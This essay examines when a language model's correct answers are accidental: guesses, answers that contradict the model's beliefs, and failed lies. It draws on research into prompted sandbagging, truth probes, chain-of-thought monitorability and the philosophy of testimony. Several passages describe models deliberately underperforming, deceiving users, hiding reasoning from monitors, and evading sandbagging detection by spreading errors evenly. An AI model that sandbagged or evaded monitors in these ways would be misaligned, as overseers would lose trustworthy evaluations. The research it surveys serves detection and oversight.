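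A position preference could have come from the way the test's designers ordered the options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) moved the options on 2,000 questions to new positions, but Llama still chose E about half the time when trying to fail. It was right on 72.1% of questions with the correct answer at E and on 4.3% with the correct answer at A. Its accuracy when answering honestly was 38.0%. The attempt to fail therefore produced many correct answers because the correct option happened to be in the model's preferred position.

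Position only partly explains Llama's choices. If Llama had ignored the content of the options, it would have chosen E about 50% of the time whether or not E was correct. It chose E 72.1% of the time when E was correct, so its knowledge still made it more likely to choose the correct answer. Some of those correct answers were probably accidents of position, while others may show that the model failed to suppress its knowledge.

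Llama chose the same letter after the rotation on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a fixed position rule. The overall distribution of letters barely changed, which is better evidence of a general preference for certain letters than of a rule applied to each question. Cacioli suggests treating sudden changes in this distribution as a sign of sandbagging. But only one small model showed the pattern, under an explicit instruction, and the method's false-alarm rate is unknown. A more capable model that was sandbagging could defeat both tests by spreading its errors evenly across positions and keeping its score believable.

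### Checking a proof

Some answers come with support that a program can check. A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from the premises or earlier steps under fixed rules. A proof checker tests every step and rejects the proof if any fails. It would reject the argument that strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and accept the one that divides both numbers by 16, although both arrive at 1/4.

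VeriLogic, the 2026 system for logic puzzles described above, rewarded models for reasoning that passed such a checker. The checker rejected any response that reached the right conclusion through an invalid step, so a model couldn't pass by making errors that happened to cancel out. It could still find a valid proof by luck, perhaps after thousands of failed attempts.

A valid proof also doesn't show what the model believes. A model trying to mislead the reader could copy out a proof that it wrongly thinks contains a mistake. The checker would accept the proof, and the reader would have good grounds for believing the conclusion, even though the model's statement was a failed lie. Checking also doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the user's intended question. If someone translates a claim incorrectly, the checker may accept a valid proof of something else.

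Proofs of this kind are rarely available outside mathematics, logic and some areas of computing. For questions about evidence, Bronder's hidden worlds offer a more limited check of whether what a model has seen is enough to settle the answer. No comparable program can check most everyday claims, such as a recommended baking temperature.

### Whether a model's internal state reveals more than another model's

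Probes are meant to reveal something private about a model, such as whether it believes its own answer, but they may instead detect features of the question that any capable model would register. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026) with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own hidden states as it processed the question, and others used a different model's hidden states for the same question.

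On the full tests, probes on the target model's own states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. A probe on Llama, for example, might predict Qwen's mistakes about as well as a probe on Qwen itself. One explanation is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

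Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, the target's own probe now did better in all nine comparisons. The gain was about 5% on this measure:

(AUC of own probe − AUC of best outside probe)/(1 − AUC of best outside probe).

That difference is small in practice. When the comparison included a larger model, Gemma-2-9B's own probe beat the best outside probe on one trivia set by 0.034 AUC. The published percentage implies AUCs of roughly 0.53 and 0.50, so even the better probe was just slightly above chance. There was no advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the models' layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with it reflecting what each model can recall.

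These probes predicted success before the model had answered, so they didn't measure whether it believed a statement it had already made. But the study suggests a control for claims about contradicted answers, which is to run a probe on another model as well. If that probe also gives the correct answer a low score, the question may just look difficult or the answer implausible. The evidence for disbelief is stronger when only the model's own probe gives a low score.

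### When models reason without writing it down

The judge that did best in the lie-detector study relies on models writing down their reasoning, and newer models can do more without it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way.

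Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often they leave content out in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both changes to training. Base models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

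Silent reasoning makes failed lies like the saboteur's harder to detect and lie detectors harder to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that researchers who label lies from a model's written reasoning will label every deception missing from that reasoning as honest. A detector that performs well on those labels may have learned to recognise only the lies that the model described in its reasoning.

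Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is responding to the same trend. In the team's December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. One way to do this is to translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train them together, so the description has to preserve information about the original activation.

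A text description of a model's activation could suggest what the model believes and what it expects to happen, whereas an ordinary truth probe gives a single score. But a description can mislead a human reader even if it helps rebuild the activation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

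A researcher could run a test on one of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. The researcher would tell the model to spoil a cake, wait for it to recommend 350°F, and translate its activations at that point into text. A description of an undercooked cake would be evidence of a failed lie, even if the model had written no reasoning. If the description mentioned only a standard baking temperature, the translation tool might have detected the familiar phrase but not the model's belief.

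## What accidental truths show about a system and whether listeners can rely on it

How a model arrived at a correct answer affects what it is likely to do next. A model that guessed 350°F will probably be wrong the next time it has to guess a temperature. A model that recited "bake at 350" while its internal state marked the claim as false will probably give the wrong temperature when the phrase doesn't apply, as with a fruit cake that needs a cooler oven. The saboteur, which gave the right temperature only because it was mistaken about ovens, will probably start giving temperatures that ruin cakes once someone corrects that mistake.

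### Whether lucky answers survive rewording

The prediction about guesses has the most evidence. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings, with output randomness turned off. They graded each answer as correct or wrong, or, for factual questions only, as "not attempted". They compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all the wordings.

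| Model and test | Correct, original wording | Correct, most common grade | Questions where the two grades differ | Questions with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, short factual questions | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, popular misconceptions | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

The small Qwen model's score didn't change, because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. These models are well behind the current leaders, and larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent.

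Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. However, a model that guesses also has more chances to be right when it is asked in several wordings. Another of their experiments suggests that both retrieval and guessing happen. When models wrote their own paraphrases of a question before answering it, most of them attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so only about one in ten of the additional answers was right. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its wrong answers by only 0.2, which looks much more like retrieval.

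Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for the difference inside 16 open models. They recorded the hidden state just before each answer, then changed the question's wording, format, context or language and measured how far the state moved, after removing shifts common to all questions. Their stability score is

1/(1 + d),

where d is the size of the move divided by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. At a score of 0.5, the state has moved as far as if the question had been about something else.

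Researchers took questions that a model had first answered correctly, calculated how stable each answer was under some kinds of change in how they asked, and tested the answers under another kind. Qwen2.5-7B stayed correct 83.8% of the time on high-stability questions and 66.3% of the time on low-stability ones. One model correctly named Nickelodeon as the channel for the series *Zoey 101*, but switched to MTV when the researchers changed how they asked.

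Low stability is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model guessed, since even the less stable answers survived about two times in three. *ComparisonQA* (2024) notes that a correct answer from an unsure model may come from a vague memory or from a shortcut in the question. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater stability. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1%, but the stability score fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

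Testers can see a similar pattern without access to a model's internal state. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added neutral text on the same topic to questions from six benchmarks. Across 26 models, answers that changed less were more likely to be correct.

Consistency is a much poorer guide to correctness on hard questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents behaved consistently in 61 cases on the hardest tasks, and the grader marked 52 of those cases wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers that the grader failed to recognise, so roughly 36 of the 61 were wrong.

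### Predictions that rest on inference

The prediction about contradicted answers is an inference. The closest evidence comes from the small model described earlier that answered YES to every logic question. This bias made it right about every valid conclusion and wrong about every invalid one, as we would expect when a surface habit determines the answer.

A proper test would need to remove the familiar cue. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which GPT-4o rewrote 100 exam questions to describe people and events without naming them. A tester could use such questions to compare correct answers that a probe marks as true with correct answers that it marks as false. If the prediction is right, the model should get more of the second group wrong after the questions are rewritten.

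The prediction about failed lies is an inference too. To test it, a researcher could take one of the models trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, tell it to spoil a cake, and record how often it recommends 350°F, then train it on accurate recipes and repeat the instruction. A model that was lying should switch to a temperature that ruins the cake. But this prediction depends on the new training changing only the belief. If the training also made the model less willing to follow harmful instructions, the model might keep recommending 350°F, now sincerely.

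### Speakers who are reliable without believing what they say

Some philosophers would object that none of this matters to a listener as long as the statements are consistently true. Jennifer Lackey defends a version of this view in *Learning from Words* (2008), where she argues against the traditional idea that a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker has it.

One of her examples is the consistent liar, which Graham (2016) retells in *Testimonial Knowledge*. A brain lesion makes Bertha lie about every wild animal she sees. She calls a deer a horse and a horse a deer. A surgeon can't safely remove the lesion, so he secretly creates another one that scrambles her beliefs in the same way. Now when she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and lies by saying "deer". Henry, who knows nothing of her history, believes her. Nearly everything Bertha says about animals is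 a failed lie, yet Henry would rarely go wrong by trusting her.

Lackey's other well-known example is a creationist teacher called Stella. Stella believes on religious grounds that evolution is false, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The pupils seem to have learned something.

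Bertha and Stella produce accidental truths in the sense used here, because they don't believe what they say, but it is no accident that their statements are true. Lackey concludes that listeners learn from a speaker's statements and can gain knowledge from them even when the speaker doesn't have that knowledge. According to Zimmerman's (2008) review of *Learning from Words*, Lackey requires the testimony itself to be reliable and listeners to have some positive reason to accept it.

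Her view also explains why a speaker who knows the truth may still teach a listener nothing. In one of Graham's cases, a father tells his sick mother that her grandson is well. He knows this is true, but to avoid upsetting her, he would have said the same if the boy were ill. The mother has a true belief but hasn't learned how her grandson is. The shop assistant that says yes to nearly every customer has the same defect, even when its data confirms the feature.

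### Replies to Lackey

Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's book, replies that Stella merely passes on what scientists know. Her pupils have knowledge, Faulkner argues, because her words connect them to someone who has it, so the traditional view needs only a small repair. Graham's version of the case blocks this reply. In it, a creationist teacher understands fossils about as well as a trained scientist does. On a field trip, she finds a fossil proving that ancient humans lived in the area, which nobody knew before. She tells her pupils this but doesn't believe it herself. If they learn it from her, their knowledge can't have come from someone who already had it.

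Robert Audi doubts that the pupils gain knowledge even in the original case. He objects that they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reports. His objection is strong if Stella would teach whatever the school board demanded, but weaker if she would refuse to teach anything the evidence didn't support.

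Faulkner accepts that people could learn from Bertha as they learn from a thermometer, by finding out that her readings are accurate. He denies that this is learning from testimony, because she isn't telling anyone what she believes. Graham answers that Henry doesn't treat her as an instrument, since he has no record of her accuracy and trusts her exactly as he would trust an honest speaker. Faulkner's comparison is still helpful for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, because it implies that they need evidence of the chatbot's accuracy before relying on it.

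Another objection is that beliefs gained from a liar are not safe, meaning that they could too easily have been false. O'Brien discusses this objection, which McCain raised against examples of his own, in *Engineered knowledge, fragility and virtue epistemology*. In one example, adapted from *Othello*, Iago falsely says he has seen Cassio with a fancy handkerchief. Othello concludes, correctly, that his wife Desdemona no longer has hers. But Iago would have told the same story even if she still had it.

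O'Brien gives two answers. The first applies to lies told to convey a truth, such as telling a child that monsters live in a dangerous attic. A parent protecting the child this way probably wouldn't bother if the attic weren't dangerous, so the child's belief that it is dangerous may be safe after all. O'Brien admits that this is less plausible for Iago, who cares only about Othello's jealous reaction. The second answer is that knowledge doesn't require safety. Iago planned for Othello to form this true belief, so its truth wasn't accidental.

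Neither answer helps with an ordinary failed lie. The cake saboteur wasn't trying to protect the user and didn't plan for the user to end up with a true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* lists testimony that was meant to mislead, but happened to be true, as a plain case of luck.

Bertha's case is harder to classify, because whether Henry's belief is safe depends on how stable her two lesions are. If either could easily heal, he could easily have ended up with a false belief. In *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, Yu (2026) considers the consistent liar the least convincing of Lackey's main cases, because the more special conditions the story needs to keep Bertha's statements true, the more their truth looks like luck. Yu still rejects the traditional requirement and would instead require a dependable route from the facts to the listener, which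 a speaker's knowledge or a well-run institution can provide.

### What would keep a model's errors in step

Bertha's statements are true because her lies exactly reverse her mistakes. If b is the rule that turns what she sees into what she believes, and l is the rule that turns what she believes into what she says, then her statements are always true only if

l(b(T)) = T for every animal T.

With only deer and horses, any consistent lie about a consistent mistake satisfies this condition, but it is much harder to satisfy with more animals. Suppose she knows ten animals, mistakes each for a different one, and lies by a fixed rule, never naming the animal she believes she saw and never using the same name for two of them. Of the 1,334,961 such rules, only one reverses her mistakes.

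In the story, a surgeon matched the two errors. A language model's false beliefs come from gaps and mistakes in its training data, while its reasons to deceive may come from an instruction or from the rewards it received, so we have no general reason to expect the two to match. The altered model that is wrong about cakes may be right about roast potatoes. The same attempt to spoil dinner would then produce a true statement about the cake and a false one about the potatoes.

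Training that rewards a model only for its final answers could do part of the surgeon's job, because it can teach the model to contradict its false beliefs. But the grader ensures that the two errors cancel out only on questions like those it checks. On other questions, the model could easily state a false belief without contradicting it, or contradict a belief that is true.

Better training data can also make a lying model less accurate. Suppose a model has false beliefs about 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions on a narrow subject and lies about all 100. It answers 90 correctly, and anyone looking only at the score would take it for an expert. A developer then adds accurate documents to the training data, and the model's correct beliefs rise from 10 to 95. If it still lies every time, its score falls from 90 to 5, whereas an honest model's score would rise from 10 to 95. A sharp drop in accuracy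 after training on better data would be a good reason to look for deception, though it could have other causes.

Stella is a more realistic model for a chatbot than Bertha. The chatbot is in Stella's position when it gives customers the new chief executive's name but still believes the old one holds the job. Its answer stays true because the company keeps the system prompt up to date and the chatbot follows it. Correcting the chatbot's belief would not change its answer. The danger is an outdated prompt, which the chatbot might repeat just as faithfully.

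These examples are compatible with the view that reliability is what matters, because the lying model's statements could easily have been false, and so it fails Lackey's own test. But they show that a past record of true statements may not be enough to establish reliability. Evidence about a model's beliefs and aims helps a user judge whether that record will continue when the questions, the instructions or the training data change.

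### Acting on an answer once

An accidental truth is good enough for someone who needs an oven temperature for one cake, because the cake bakes at 350°F whether the recommendation was sincere, guessed, recited or malicious.

The user doesn't know beforehand that the answer is true and has to decide how far to trust it. If the model's accuracy on similar questions under similar conditions is known, that may be all the user needs. The decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A spoiled cake does little harm, but a wrong drug dose may be impossible to undo, so it makes sense to check the dose against an independent source. Once the source confirms it, the user has a good reason to believe the answer, however the model arrived at it.

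### Relying on a system in new settings

An accidental truth is usually not enough for a user who plans to rely on the system again. A lucky guess gives little reason to expect another correct answer, and a contradicted answer may depend on a cue that the next question lacks. After a failed lie, the next lie may succeed. The exception is a system like Stella, where something dependable keeps the answers true and the user knows what it is.

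People rarely check a stranger's directions, and they usually have good reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) lists background evidence that makes this trust reasonable, including the damage lying does to a person's reputation, the values most people learn growing up, and how seldom strangers gain by lying. Zimmerman adds that people who say false or unfounded things for their own advantage vastly outnumber conscientious speakers like Stella, so a listener does well to reject statements that don't reflect the speaker's own view.

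Much of this evidence concerns human upbringing and social life, and it doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot. A developer has a reason to prevent its model from deceiving people, because its reputation may suffer, but that doesn't show that it has succeeded. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, a thesis on trust and testimony, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary testifier. That fits how a careful user might treat a model, trusting it on the kinds of question where someone has tested it and checking its answers on others.

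A user can also pick a trustworthy system only by luck. In a case that Graham takes from Lackey, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. The passer-by gives correct directions, but everyone else nearby is incompetent or a liar, and the visitor had no reason to pick her. Someone who chooses a chatbot at random from a list of mostly unreliable ones is in much the same position, even if the one they choose is excellent.

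### Judging a model's dispositions

A tester who wants to know whether a model tends to deceive people should count a failed lie against it as much as a successful one. Even though the answer turned out to be true, it shows the same willingness to mislead.

The same applies to unsupported claims. When Qwen3-32B named a candidate without looking up the missing entry, the 11 answers that were right by luck showed the same habit as the 10 that were wrong.

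A mismatch between statement and belief doesn't always count against a speaker. Stella contradicts her belief because she thinks her pupils should hear what the evidence supports. A chatbot that gives the company's current information instead of its own outdated belief may be doing what its developers and users want. To tell this chatbot from the saboteur, a tester could change the information in the prompt, see whether the answer changes too, and then look for signs that the model expects its answer to mislead.
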